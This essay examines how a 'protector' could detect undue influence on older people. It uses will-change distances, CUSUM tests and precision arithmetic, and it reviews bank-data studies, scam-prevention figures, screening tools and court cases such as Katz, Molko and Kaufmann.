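People make too few wills to calculate a deviation score. Ruth has made two, so there is only one change and no usual variation to measure it against. A protector can still compare the structure of the wills by looking at how much of the estate has been reassigned, how new the recipient is, and how much of the earlier plan remains.

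The amount that has moved is half the sum of the absolute changes in everyone's shares, because the sum counts each moved pound twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

| Beneficiary | Old will | New will | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Son | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Church | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| Friend | 0% | 80% | 80 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 160 points |

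Half of 160 is 80, so Ruth's new will redirects 80% of her estate. The scale runs from 0%, when nothing changes, to 100%, when the old beneficiaries receive nothing.

The 80% distance between the wills doesn't depend on who gained. It would have been the same if Ruth had left everything to her church, which she had belonged to for thirty years and already provided for. So the protector also needs to know that the friend appears in no earlier will and that Ruth met her eight months ago. A change is also more out of character for someone like Anna Rea, who had kept her old will for almost thirty years, than for someone who rewrites hers every other year.

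Courts have also upheld changes with large distances. Marjorie Woodfin's 2018 amendment moved at least three-quarters of the remainder to Julie, whose share under the 1999 family trust was one quarter. Frank Gersbach's new will moved about half his estate to Tom Warren. Under this measure, both changes would have gone to a human for questions, which seems right, but a protector that treated the distance as a probability of undue influence would have misjudged them.

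The protector's choice of earlier document also matters. Zahn recounts that Marjorie amended the trust several times after her husband's death. Suppose a protector flags any will that reallocates more than 25% of the estate compared with the previous will, and Ruth signs five new wills, each giving her friend another 16%. None would be flagged, although together they reallocate 80%. The protector can catch such gradual changes by comparing each new will with the oldest one on file as well as the previous one.

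A will may cover only part of what a person leaves. Gregoria C de Baca had already transferred most of her land to Viola by deed, so comparing wills alone would have missed most of what Viola received. The protector should calculate each recipient's share of everything the person gives away, including lifetime gifts and joint accounts.

### Value reversals

Leaving a church can't be measured as an amount or a percentage, so it can be recognised as a break from an earlier commitment only if someone recorded that commitment beforehand. A useful record would contain the commitment in Ruth's own words, the date, what she had done about it, and anything she said would change her mind. The last item matters because many commitments have limits. A woman who promises to keep the family home "as long as I can manage the stairs" does not break her promise if she sells it after a fall leaves her unable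 to climb them.

Each commitment in the record then needs a weight, so that giving up a thirty-year practice counts for more than dropping a New Year's resolution. One simple rule multiplies the years a person has held a commitment by the proportion of occasions on which she acted on it. If Ruth went to church on nine Sundays in ten for thirty years, her attendance would weigh 27. If she pledged five years ago to donate to an animal charity every year, but did so only once, that commitment would weigh 1. These numbers can rank her commitments, but they have no natural unit and don't determine where to set a trigger. A rule that counted recent years more heavily would be just as reasonable.

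This is the hardest of the three triggers to measure, partly because it has no unit and partly because actions are an imperfect record of values. In Ruth's contented history, she kept going to church for her husband's sake, so her score of 27 partly reflects her marriage. A person may also care deeply about something for decades and have no occasion to act on it.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a contradiction. Ruth might leave her parish and join another, or stop attending but keep praying at home. Commitments can also conflict. If she misses church to nurse a sick friend, she may be acting on a value the church taught her. A protector can apply one formula to every payment, but to identify a contradiction it has to interpret Ruth's words and conduct each time, and two careful people could disagree.

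The evidence is also thin. Ruth's bank might notice only that she had cancelled a monthly donation, which could mean lost faith, a tighter budget or a quarrel over the new organ. Given these problems, a value reversal on its own seems a better reason to start a conversation than to delay a decision. It is more informative when it coincides with a large transfer or a rewritten will. Even a perfect measure would show only that Ruth had changed, not whether the change was her own.

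### Influence that moves slowly

A patient influencer can avoid all these triggers by never asking for much more than last time. Suppose Ruth starts by giving her friend £200 a month and increases the gift by 4% each month. A rule that flags monthly increases above 10% will never be triggered. After 36 months the monthly gift is £821, 4.1 times the original amount.

The mistake is to let the baseline move with the gift. The protector can fix a reference period instead, and add up small excesses over it until they become convincing. Statisticians call this a cumulative-sum or CUSUM test, and it comes from factory quality control. The software company JMP recommends it, in JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, for gradual drift that no sudden shift accompanies. The running total changes each month as follows:

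new total = old total + this month's deviation score − k

If the result is negative, the total restarts at zero. The test raises a flag when the total exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. In the university slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) sets k at half the size of the shift to be detected and notes that a larger h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Common settings are k = ½ and h = 5.

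Take the fixed reference to be £200 a month, with a usual spread of £50. Ignoring random variation, the test runs like this:

| Month | Gift | Deviation score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £208 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | £216 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | £225 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | £234 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 5 | £243 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 6 | £253 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 7 | £263 | 1.26 | 1.87 |
| 8 | £274 | 1.47 | 2.85 |
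| 9 | £285 | 1.69 | 4.04 |
| 10 | £296 | 1.92 | 5.46 |

The running total passes 5 in month 10, when no single gift has yet been two spreads above normal. A plain deviation score with the same fixed reference would have passed its cutoff of 3.5 in month 17, when the gift was £390. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the reference fixed, and using a running total brings detection forward by another seven months.

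*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms at these settings, or almost 39 years of monthly gifts. Ruth would probably get false alarms more often, because the calculation assumes a process that stays steady apart from random noise, and people's giving does not.

Honest changes can be gradual too. Ruth might be paying her friend for more hours of help as her hip gets worse, or covering a grandson's rising rent. If those payments grew by 4% a month, the table would be identical and the test would still flag month 10. Bolton and Hand recognise that honest customers change their behaviour over time, and describe models that update to avoid false alarms. But a baseline that updates automatically would also come to treat a slow influencer's requests as normal. A protector could update the baseline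 only after somebody has asked Ruth about the change, which keeps the test useful but means she occasionally has to answer questions about honest payments.

### When the baseline is already compromised

Fixing the reference period helps only if that period was free of influence. Anna Rea had lived with Rita for about six years when she made her disputed will, so a protector that compared her decisions with those from the previous five years would have used only years in which she depended on Rita. If Rita had been coercing her throughout, which the Court of Appeal found no evidence of, the protector would have treated coerced decisions as normal.

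The outlier-resistant score relies on the median and the MAD, which each have a breakdown point of about 50%. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe the breakdown point as the largest share of the data that can take arbitrary values without making an estimate useless. If a friend pressured Ruth into making a minority of her recorded payments, the median can still reflect her own habits. Once those payments are the majority, the median reflects the friend's demands, and Ruth's own choices become the outliers. If she then stopped paying, a protector might flag her refusal as out of character.

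An older baseline is less likely to have been shaped by the influence, but more likely to be out of date. Ruth's habits from before her husband's death may be free of her friend's influence but a bad guide to what she wants as a widow. A rule that checks large, irreversible acts without using a baseline avoids this trade-off, so it is worth keeping alongside the statistical rules.

### Decisions that never happen

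Undue influence can also stop a person from doing something, as when the woman in Bacon's case kept the old man from revoking his will. After he signed it, there was no new transaction to compare with his earlier decisions.

A protector can notice a missing act if the act was regular. If Ruth has sent each grandchild a cheque every December for ten years and sends none this year, the record shows a gap, and a cumulative-sum test that looks for decreases would pick up a slower decline. If someone stops her from making her first will, ringing a solicitor or accepting an invitation to live with her son, the record shows no gap, because nobody expected these acts on a particular date. A rule that Ruth should review her will every few years would create an expected date, although a controlling friend might sit beside her while she did it.

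### Harm spread over many ordinary acts

Ruth's friend could also take the £40,000 as 200 payments of £200, each of them normal for Ruth. *Visual Analytics of Anomalous User Behaviors* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "collective behaviour" for a set of acts that is anomalous as a whole, even if each act looks normal by itself. Money launderers similarly split large sums to stay under a reporting limit, a practice known as smurfing.

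Jensen and Iosifidis describe the usual remedy, which is for a bank to score accounts or whole customers as well as single transactions. For Ruth, the protector could total what each recipient gets in a year and apply the deviation score or a fixed limit to the totals. The 200 payments would then appear as one sum of £40,000, provided they all fell within the year and went to the same name.

Money that benefits Ruth's friend may not go to the friend directly. The friend could ask Ruth to pay the friend's landlord, garage and credit card bill, or could take cash while doing Ruth's shopping. To add up these payments, the protector has to learn whose rent it was and who spent the cash. With each step, the protector learns more about the friendship and comes closer to the relationship monitoring that a decision-level check was supposed to avoid.

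## How well does each kind of check find real exploitation?

A protector can judge any check by the share of influenced people it catches and the share of uninfluenced people it flags by mistake. Calculating either share requires knowing who really was influenced, and experts have no settled method for deciding that. According to *Assessing Undue Influence*, even the published advice to mental health professionals on how to reach an opinion is contradictory.

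No known study compares decision checks with relationship monitoring on the same people. Researchers and regulators have instead measured related problems: lost mental capacity, financial exploitation of every kind, and payments to scammers.

### Bank records before a loss of capacity

Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, studied customers of Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank. When someone registers a power of attorney with the bank, it asks whether the customer has lost the capacity to manage money. The researchers matched each of 16,742 customers whose attorneys said yes with three customers who had no such report (50,226 in all), by age, gender, income, number of transactions and how deprived the neighbourhood was ten years before registration.

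They then compared the groups on 344 indicators over those ten years. Of these, 303 were types of transaction and 41 covered things like overdrafts, online logins and lost cards. The table shows some of the differences in the last five years before registration.

| At least one transaction of this kind | Lost-capacity group compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Attendance allowance (a benefit for people who need personal care) | +29.8 percentage points |
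| Gas and electricity | +5.1 |
| Appliance insurance | +2.9 |
| Animal charities | +1.1 |
| Mobile phone | −7.6 |
| Gardening | −7.9 |
| Clothing | −9.1 |
| Hotels | −9.6 |

The customers who lost capacity also logged in to online banking about one fewer time a month, lost more cards and asked for more PIN resets. They reported slightly more fraud, roughly two extra reports per hundred people over five years.

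Ten years before registration, these customers were already spending more than the controls on charity, insurance and household bills. Their borrowing and everyday spending fell below the controls' nine years before, and at eight years they were receiving more support and travelling less. Their spending on hobbies dropped at seven years and on self-care at six. They used the bank's services less from four years before registration, and their financial errors increased only in the last two years.

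The study measured lost capacity, not undue influence. A bank might use the early signs to identify customers who need more care, but it would miss anyone who is coerced while of sound mind. The extra charitable giving is also hard to interpret, because the same payment could be a free choice, the result of pressure, or a mistake. Trendl and colleagues mention earlier research linking early Alzheimer's disease with generosity, but they also suggest that people might get more cold calls because they stay at home, or might forget a direct debit and set up another.

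The differences are also group averages, and Trendl and colleagues did not turn them into an alert about individuals. But they do show how an alert based on one indicator would perform. If a bank flagged everyone who received attendance allowance, the share flagged would be 29.8 points higher in the lost-capacity group than among controls. For example, it might flag about 40% of the lost-capacity group and 10% of controls. An alert for gifts to animal charities would be almost useless, because the gap is 1.1 points. Combining many indicators should work better, but how much better is unknown.

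Fraud reports rose sharply in the month of registration. Trendl and colleagues think that a fraud sometimes prompted the family to register, and that in other cases the attorney discovered an old fraud after gaining access to the account. If so, a relative who knew the customer could recognise fraud in the records that nobody had reported.

### Reading statements and then asking

In *The WALLET Study*, Lichtenberg, Tarraf and colleagues (2022) collected twelve months of bank statements from 46 Americans aged 60 or over, many of whom had early memory loss. A personal finance expert led a review of the statements for late fees, unusually large payments, patterns of cash withdrawal and several payments for the same thing. The team then interviewed each person twice, mostly by telephone. The finance expert, a social worker and a psychologist decided together whether each person had been exploited.

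They concluded that nine of the 46 had been exploited, five by scammers and four by family or friends. They could not establish how much money the victims had lost.

In the interviews, participants explained things the statements did not show, such as what large payments were for, whether they regularly helped someone else, and who else had authority over the account. Taxes and one-off purchases made spending vary a lot over the year, and a simple deviation score might flag that variation. The statements also did not show most cash withdrawals, because many people took extra cash when they paid for shopping with a debit card.

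Lichtenberg and colleagues counted how many of four warning signs each person had: missed bills, late fees, regular financial help to others, and overpayment in one category of spending. Each extra sign multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 2.5, but the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.1. When they added a 56-item interview scale about the person's financial decisions to the analysis, the link between the warning signs and exploitation weakened and was no longer statistically significant. The interview therefore looks more informative than the warning signs, but the comparison is partly circular because the team also used questions from that scale to look for exploitation.

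For the same reason, the study provides no accuracy figure for statements alone, but its data give a rough upper limit for a rule that flags anyone who regularly helps someone else financially. Of the 46 participants, 26 did so. Even if all nine exploited people were among them, the rule would have been right about only nine of the 26, or 35%. For exploitation by family or friends, which is closer to undue influence, it would have been right about four at most, or 15%. Both limits would probably be lower in the general population, where fewer than one in five older people are likely to have been exploited in this way.

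The project later grew to 150 participants (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Early memory loss and financial capacity A "Real World" Assessment*). In this larger group, people who were more depressed overspent more, even after allowing for cognitive status (Flores and Lichtenberg, 2024, *PREDICTING EXCESSIVE SPENDING IN OLDER ADULTS*). The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it is a reminder that unusual spending can have causes other than another person's influence.

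Asking people about themselves may also help. *Subjective Cognitive Decline and Excessive Spending in WALLET study participants* (Flores, Hall and Lichtenberg, 2025) covers 83 participants with early memory loss, 25 of whom said it was affecting their financial decisions. Those 25 were more likely than the others to spend excessively and scored higher on a measure of vulnerability to exploitation. So at least some people know they are having trouble, although a person under someone's influence may be less willing to admit it.

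### How often banks stop scam payments

The clearest measurements of bank checks concern scams. ASIC's *Scam prevention, detection and response by the four major banks* (2023), a review by Australia's corporate and financial services regulator, found that the country's four largest banks stopped about 13% of the scam payments their customers made. ASIC's *Anti-scam practices of banks outside the four major banks* (2024) covers 15 smaller banks. Customers of those that supplied usable data made scam payments worth A$232 million in the 2022–23 financial year. These banks stopped 19% of that amount and recovered 20% of the rest. The four largest banks had improved by then-later measurements, stopping 24% in the nine months ending in March 2024.

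A bank can place a temporary hold on a payment while someone looks into a concern. Only two of the 15 smaller banks could hold payments on every channel, such as online transfers and cards. Between ASIC's two measurements, the four largest banks added more ways to slow payments down, but they also introduced new anti-scam strategies, and Australia opened a National Anti-Scam Centre. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 13% to 24% came from holds.

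These percentages measure how much scam money banks stopped, but not how many honest payments they delayed, so a bank that blocked every payment would score 100%. The percentages also depend on knowing which payments were scams. Many scam victims eventually realise that the promised prize or investment does not exist, but someone like the frightened Ruth may never complain, so her £40,000 would not appear in the figures.

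Staff can miss signs too. In one case from ASIC's 2024 review, a scammer posing as a customer's bank called her and got her to ring the real bank for help setting up extra login security. She then lost about A$20,000. After she complained, the bank found that the employee who took her call had missed red flags and could have recognised that someone was coaching her. Better training might help staff catch such cases, but a single case doesn't show how often trained staff would succeed.

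### Screening tools for relationships

Some checklists cover evidence from relationships, and the best documented is the *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016). Quinn, Nerenberg and two colleagues developed it for staff of Adult Protective Services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults in the United States. Its tick boxes are grouped into four categories, which match the four factors in California's statute.

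The CUIST tests decisions as well as relationships. Its boxes for isolating someone from visitors or moving into her home concern the relationship, while those for new beneficiaries on a will concern decisions. The box for excessive gifts "in light of length and nature of relationship" requires evidence about both.

Both versions of Ruth would get the same ticks for the new will and the £40,000, but the tactics section separates them. Its examples of instilling fear include threats of abandonment and nursing home placement, which are close to what the friend uses against the frightened Ruth. Relational evidence can distinguish cases that look identical on paper, if somebody obtains it. That may be hard, because the main witness would be Ruth herself, who is afraid of losing her friend, and the friend answers her telephone.

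The form's developers held focus groups with 33 Adult Protective Services workers, tried a draft with 15, and interviewed experts and administrators. They left to later research whether different workers would complete the form consistently and whether it identifies real undue influence. It appears to have no published error rates. The form has no score or cutoff, so its error rate would depend on the user. A worker who became suspicious after one tick would flag far more clients than one who wanted ticks in all four categories.

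Investigators still learn to use the form, which is among the handouts in the Academy for Professional Excellence's *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual* (2023). This is some evidence that practitioners find it useful, but they normally use it after someone has reported a concern. Applying it continuously to everyone with a carer could produce many more false alarms.

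The relational warning signs that courts use have the same gap. Judges drew them from disputed wills, which don't show how often a carer helps arrange a will that the whole family considers fair. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often a carer's help is a false warning sign.

### Relatives and strangers

The best check may depend on who the exploiter is. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* analyses 155,415 reports that American banks and other financial firms filed between June 2022 and June 2023. About 80% concerned scams by strangers, and about 20% concerned theft by someone the victim knew and trusted. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the theft cases, followed by professional carers.

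In FinCEN's earlier analysis, from 2019, 38% of the reports concerned theft, and a family member was involved in 46% of the thefts, according to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living. FinCEN cautions that banks may detect theft by relatives less often than scams, so the drop from 38% to 20% does not necessarily mean that such theft has become rarer. Of the nine victims in the WALLET study, about half were exploited by scammers and the rest by people they knew. Nine victims are far too few to establish a rate, but the split fits the suspicion that bank reports undercount exploitation by family and friends.

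Decision triggers seem better suited to detecting exploitation by strangers. A transfer to a stranger usually has a new recipient and an unusual size, and the bank can notice both without knowing anything about the customer's friends. But many scams involve no decision by the customer. Most of the scam reports mentioned account takeover, in which a criminal gets into an account and moves the money. Catching account takeovers is valuable, but it is little evidence of how well a bank would recognise a decision a customer made under pressure.

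A relative is rarely a new recipient, but a yearly total for each recipient could still reveal the payments, because FinCEN found that people who steal from relatives often make little effort to hide it. They transfer money to themselves, write themselves cheques or pay their own bills from the victim's account. The total doesn't show whether the account holder wanted to give the money, which depends on what happened between the two people.

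Most suspects are close to the victim, and 46% of suspected thefts involved a family member, but this doesn't make closeness suspicious. A protector who sees a son living nearby and paying his mother's bills needs to know what share of such sons steal. That share is likely to be tiny, because so many families live this way without any theft. A beneficiary's role is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask after a large gift than as a reason to watch every son.

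A stranger can also become an intimate, as in a romance scam, where the scammer builds a relationship with the victim, often through a dating website, before asking for money. Monitoring relationships might detect the growing attachment before a payment rule flagged a transfer, but it would also pick up every genuine romance late in life, including the companionship in Ruth's contented history.

### What a flag is worth

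Because undue influence is probably uncommon, even a fairly accurate trigger will mostly flag people who are acting freely. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are unduly influenced in a year. A trigger based on unusual decisions catches 60 of them and also flags 3% of the other 9,900, which is 297 people. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60 out of 357, or 17%.

Suppose someone then talks to all 357 and upholds the concern in 80% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones.

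| | Influenced people | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the trigger | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| Still suspected after the inquiry | 48 | 30 | 62% |

Suspicions are much more reliable after the inquiry, but 52 of the 100 victims get no help. The trigger never flagged 40 of them, and the inquiry wrongly cleared another 12. Improving the inquiry could help only those 12. Finding the other 40, many of whom could have been influenced slowly, requires a better trigger.

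The calculation is simpler in odds. Before any check, the odds that a given person is influenced are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by the trigger's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate (60 ÷ 3, or 20). The inquiry multiplies them by 80 ÷ 10, or 8. The final odds are 160 to 99, which is the same 62%.

The multiplication works only if the inquiry brings new information. A clerk who reviews Ruth's £40,000 transfer and finds it large has learned nothing, because its size is why the trigger flagged it. The interviews in the WALLET study added facts that the statements lacked, so they could in principle serve as this kind of inquiry. Lichtenberg and colleagues did not measure how often the interviews cleared a decision that had an innocent explanation or missed a real victim.

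Precision also depends on how common undue influence is. If only 20 people in 10,000 were influenced, the same trigger would have a precision of 4%, and the same inquiry would raise it to 24%. A trigger that performs well among people already referred to Adult Protective Services could therefore perform badly among all of a bank's customers.

A false alarm rate of 3% per person per year is also a demanding target. If each person makes 200 payments a year and errors are independent, the trigger can wrongly flag only about one honest payment in 6,600. In the simulation of Alzheimer's patients by Akter and colleagues, the purely financial model wrongly flagged roughly 3% of honest transactions, so a person who makes 200 payments a year would be wrongly questioned six or seven times. A trigger limited to wills, house sales and very large transfers would have a better chance of meeting the target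 because people rarely make those decisions.

### The same arithmetic for relationship monitoring

Relationship monitoring might catch more victims because it can detect isolation or intimidation before any money moves. Suppose it catches 75 of the 100, and the same inquiry follows. The table shows the results at three invented false alarm rates.

| Check | False alarm rate | Flagged: true / false | After the inquiry: true / false | Final precision |
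|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trigger | 3% | 60 / 297 | 48 / 30 | 62% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 75 / 198 | 60 / 20 | 75% |
| Monitoring | 5% | 75 / 495 | 60 / 50 | 55% |
| Monitoring | 10% | 75 / 990 | 60 / 99 | 38% |

If monitoring has a false alarm rate of 2%, it finds more victims than the decision trigger and leads to fewer innocent people being accused. At 5%, it finds 12 more victims but also produces about 20 more mistaken suspicions and requires 213 more inquiries. At 10%, most of the people still under suspicion at the end are innocent. The two approaches have equal precision at 3.75%, but nobody has measured whether the real rate is higher or lower.

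Continuous observation may produce a high rate of false alarms. Dependence on a carer, a new friendship and a quarrel with the children are all common in old age, and a protector has many chances to mistake them for signs of exploitation. But a skilled observer who knows the family might make very few such mistakes, so the rate has to be measured.

The inquiry may also help less after monitoring than after a decision trigger. A protector who flagged Ruth's friendship because the friend seems to isolate her has already used much of the evidence that an inquiry would collect. If the inquiry upheld 20% of false alarms instead of 10%, final precision in the 5% row would fall from 55% to 38%. After a decision trigger, evidence about the relationship is still new. Courts gain from combining evidence in the same way when they look for both a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances.

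The number of victims each check misses is the hardest to measure, because investigators rarely look at people nobody has flagged. In the example, the decision trigger leaves 40 victims among 9,643 unflagged people, so researchers who interviewed 500 of those people at random would expect to find about two victims. Testing triggers on decided court cases would take less effort, but those include only cases that somebody noticed and could afford to bring.

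## How can a genuine change of mind be told from an induced one?

Decision triggers flag change, and many of the most personal decisions are abrupt. People marry late, convert, stop speaking to a brother or give half their savings to a cause. The contented Ruth's departure from her church is one too. A protector who treated breaks with the past as evidence against her would doubt the decisions she cares about most.

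### Five converts in California

In 1977 the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church, the religious movement led by Sun Myung Moon, asked a San Francisco court to make them temporary conservators, which would give them legal control over their children for thirty days. They planned to use that time for "deprogramming", counselling meant to undo the group's teaching. Justice Sims (1977) reviewed the case on appeal in *Katz v. Superior Court*.

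The parents relied on evidence of sudden change. Their nearly identical declarations listed "abrupt personality changes", assets passing to the group's leaders, and signs of mind control. Barbara Underwood's father testified that his daughter, who was 25 and had belonged to the church for four years, used to be curious and critical but was now childlike and artificially cheerful. He said her hobbies and career plans had changed, her voice had become higher, and she raised money for many hours a day in return for little more than food and a place to sleep. Under cross-examination, he agreed that she looked healthy.

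A psychiatrist for the parents interviewed the five for about an hour and a quarter. He reported fixed smiles, poor memories of childhood, and answers that seemed to come from a limited set. He blamed "coercive persuasion", a term for techniques used on prisoners in the Korean War. A psychologist saw the same thing in drawings she had asked the five to make, though she admitted that her findings fitted no category in the standard diagnostic manual. The members' own psychologist tested them and found nothing wrong, and their psychiatrist thought their experiences were typical of religious devotion.

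After more than two weeks of evidence, the trial judge granted the orders without saying which facts he thought the parents had proved. He said, "I could see the love here of a parent for his child", and added that he hardly needed to go beyond that.

Sims set the orders aside for the two members who were still challenging them, on three grounds:

- The statute allowed a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". Sims thought these words might make sense for lost property, which a court can measure. They were too vague for beliefs, since advertisers and salesmen work on everybody and no agreed truth exists against which to measure a religious deception.
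- A court could take control of an adult's person only if she was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for her own food, clothing or shelter. To allow more would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".
- To decide whether faith or coercion had changed these people, a court would have to judge their faith, which the constitution forbids.

Sims did not find that the five had chosen freely. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the experts' theory, and that the parents' testimony would support the orders if a judge believed it. But nearly everything Underwood's father described would also fit a young woman who had entered a strict convent, and whether an observer sees symptoms or devotion depends largely on what he thinks of the cause she has joined.

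Later events further weaken the case for treating reversal as proof of influence. Within three weeks of the orders, Underwood and two others had accepted the conservatorships and dropped their challenge. The lawyers who had represented Underwood could not establish whether she had done so freely. Her second change of mind was much faster than her first, and it happened while she was in the custody of people who wanted her to change it. Anyone who treats a sudden reversal as proof of influence must also distrust her return to her parents.

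The members in *Katz* faced custody and forced counselling, so the ruling is an argument against acting on a change of mind alone, but not against asking someone a question.

### A question that a court could answer

Eleven years later, California's Supreme Court let two former members sue the same church. Mosk (1988), in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, described how one of them, a 27-year-old law graduate named David Molko, met two recruiters at a San Francisco bus stop. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. They took him to dinner and then to a farm, where lectures and group exercises filled the day and a member accompanied him everywhere. On his twelfth day with the group, someone told him it was part of the Unification Church. He stayed, and later gave it $6,000. He left after his parents hired deprogrammers, who abducted him and spent three days deprogramming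 him in a motel.

The church argued that Molko had known the truth before he formally joined. Molko answered that by then he could no longer refuse. Mosk let a jury decide, although he noted that experts disagreed about whether brainwashing exists. He distinguished *Katz* because Molko was complaining that recruiters had hidden who they were to get him into a controlled setting, and was not asking anyone to judge the church's teachings or even to doubt that he had sincerely believed them. Mosk contrasted this with a novice entering a monastery, who knowingly submits to strong influence.

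A protector can use the same distinction by checking what Ruth knew when she made a decision and when she had learned it. Both facts can be dated, and checking them doesn't require forming an opinion about her friend or her lost faith.

### Do courts protect choices or families?

The trial judge's remark about parental love resembles a bias that legal scholars have found in disputes over wills. Melanie Leslie argued in *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom* (1996) that juries often judge beneficiaries from their own point of view instead of the testator's, and so enforce prevailing morality. Ray Madoff argued in *Unmasking Undue Influence* (1997) that the doctrine really serves to keep wealth in families.

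Spivack builds on both and traces the bias to the seventeenth century. At that time, judges in Chancery, an English court that decided by conscience more than by fixed rules, openly objected to wills that took property away from a dead man's "Name and Blood". Later judges talked about the testator's free will instead. Spivack thinks they were still protecting families but no longer admitted it. She would rather have legislatures decide openly whether relatives are entitled to a share.

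Her example of plain bigotry is the will of Robert Kaufmann, a New York multimillionaire. Quimbee's *In re Kaufmann's Will* describes how Kaufmann hired Walter Weiss, a lawyer who no longer practised, as his financial consultant. Weiss moved in with him, ran the household and managed the investments while Kaufmann painted, and the two appeared in public as an affectionate couple. Kaufmann died in 1959 and left Weiss nearly everything. His relatives sued, and two juries found undue influence (New York Appellate Division, 1964). New York's highest court accepted the result in 1965. According to LexPlug's *In re the Probate of the Will of Kaufmann*, the court reasoned that Kaufmann was pliable and relied on Weiss's judgment in almost everything that mattered.

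If a rich painter had let his wife run the house and the investments and left her his estate, few people would have been surprised. The law would have helped her too, because courts in several American states hold that marriage by itself does not create the confidential relationship needed for a presumption of undue influence. Kaufmann and Weiss could not marry. Prejudice aside, there was also evidence that Weiss, a beneficiary, had concealed what he knew, which would count against a wife as well. Kaufmann had written a letter to explain his will to his family, and Weiss knew about it at the time. According to *In re the Probate of the Will of Kaufmann*, Weiss later told Kaufmann's aunt that he had not known.

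Judges have also distrusted older women who favour younger men. In *In re Will of Moses* (1969), Mississippi's Supreme Court struck down the will of Fannie Moses, a widow who had left most of her property to Clarence Holland, her lawyer and lover, who was fifteen years younger. Another lawyer had drafted the will without Holland's involvement, but the majority objected that this lawyer had written down her wishes without giving her any real advice about them. The majority denied that it was ruling on the morality of the affair, but it treated the affair as a further reason to infer influence. Holland's position as her lawyer would have been enough to justify questions about the will.

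The same court later decided *Estate of Reid* (2002), in which a woman of 78 had adopted a law student of 24 and left him her estate. Spivack points to evidence that she had clearly stated her wish to do both. One textbook for law students lists the case in a note on wills that favour a lover, although the court papers mention only hugs and say she regarded him as a son. Spivack observes that textbooks now use *Kaufmann* to warn against prejudice and *Reid* to show why the doctrine is needed, and she thinks only the target of the prejudice has changed.

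### The defenders' reply

In *Influence*, MacKenzie, Blum and Swanda, a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a neuropsychologist, answer these critics. They argue that the doctrine protects the process of deciding and is not meant to secure any particular result. They cite a 1993 Illinois ruling that a blood relative does not automatically have a better claim than anyone else. In a 2006 Oregon case, a man's children from an earlier marriage challenged a will that favoured his second wife. They lost because he had knowingly made the will to get the care he wanted at the end of his life. Unrelated people can also use the doctrine if they stood to inherit under an earlier plan.

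MacKenzie and colleagues also reject Spivack's complaint that courts believe in a self free of all influence. Judges often say that every will is the product of some influence and that their task is to decide whether the influence was undue.

This answer explains the doctrine's purpose well, but it is less convincing about how people apply it, because jurors do not have to explain their verdicts and a few gifts upheld on appeal do not show how often unconventional ones fail. Courts also draw on convention whenever they ask whether a gift is "unnatural".

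### Is a person's own past a fairer standard?

A protector could compare a person's decision only with their own past decisions, rather than with what the average family does. This would help people who have long lived unconventionally. Kaufmann, for example, had provided for Weiss in wills of 1953, 1954 and 1955, so his 1958 gift to Weiss would hardly have looked out of character.

It would also reveal pressure toward a conventional choice. If a woman had always meant to leave her house to a friend but rewrote her will for a son who had just moved in, a judge might find the new will natural. A protector who had seen the old wills would ask about the change. Relatives do apply such pressure. According to a decision published by the New York courts, an elderly woman's nephews kept telephoning her lawyer in 2005 to say that she wanted to leave them more. The lawyer visited her four times, and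 each time she told him she had no intention of changing her will.

But this baseline shifts the bias onto people who change, such as converts, late brides and men who come out at fifty. Their earlier decisions may not have been especially free either. According to *In re the Probate of the Will of Kaufmann*, employees of Kaufmann's family kept his financial records in Washington until 1948. A baseline from those years would have reflected a life that his relatives helped to run, and his first will in favour of Weiss would have looked unusual against it. Many people also make a conventional first will without much thought, so their later wills are more likely to move property away from the family than back to it.

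The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a child, change what a person values in ways she could not have foreseen, so her earlier preferences cannot settle what she should want now. The same may be true of someone who has lost her faith.

How much the remaining bias matters depends on what a flag leads to. A convert who only has to answer a few questions loses little, but the members in *Katz* stood to lose their freedom. A protector that uses a person's past to decide when to ask questions therefore still needs another way to judge the answers.

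### When is a changed preference one's own?

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire is a person's own when she endorses it. On this view, an addict's craving is his own if he is content with it, but not if he hates it. A protector could apply this test by asking Ruth, when her friend is out of the room, why she changed her will and whether she is glad she did. A frightened Ruth might say that she had no choice. The protector needs to know almost nothing about the friendship except who gains from the change, so that person can be kept out of the room.

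However, if the frightened Ruth believes the friend's story that her children plan to put her in a home, she may disinherit them wholeheartedly and tell anyone who asks that the will is what she wants. Asking whether she endorses the will can reveal pressure she resents, but not a false belief someone has planted.

In John Christman's 1991 account, whether a preference is a person's own depends on how she acquired it. Roughly, it is her own if she would not have resisted the process had she paid attention to it and been able to think clearly about it. Molko said he would never have gone near the church if he had known what it was. Ruth might feel the same about her will if she learned that her friend had invented the children's plan.

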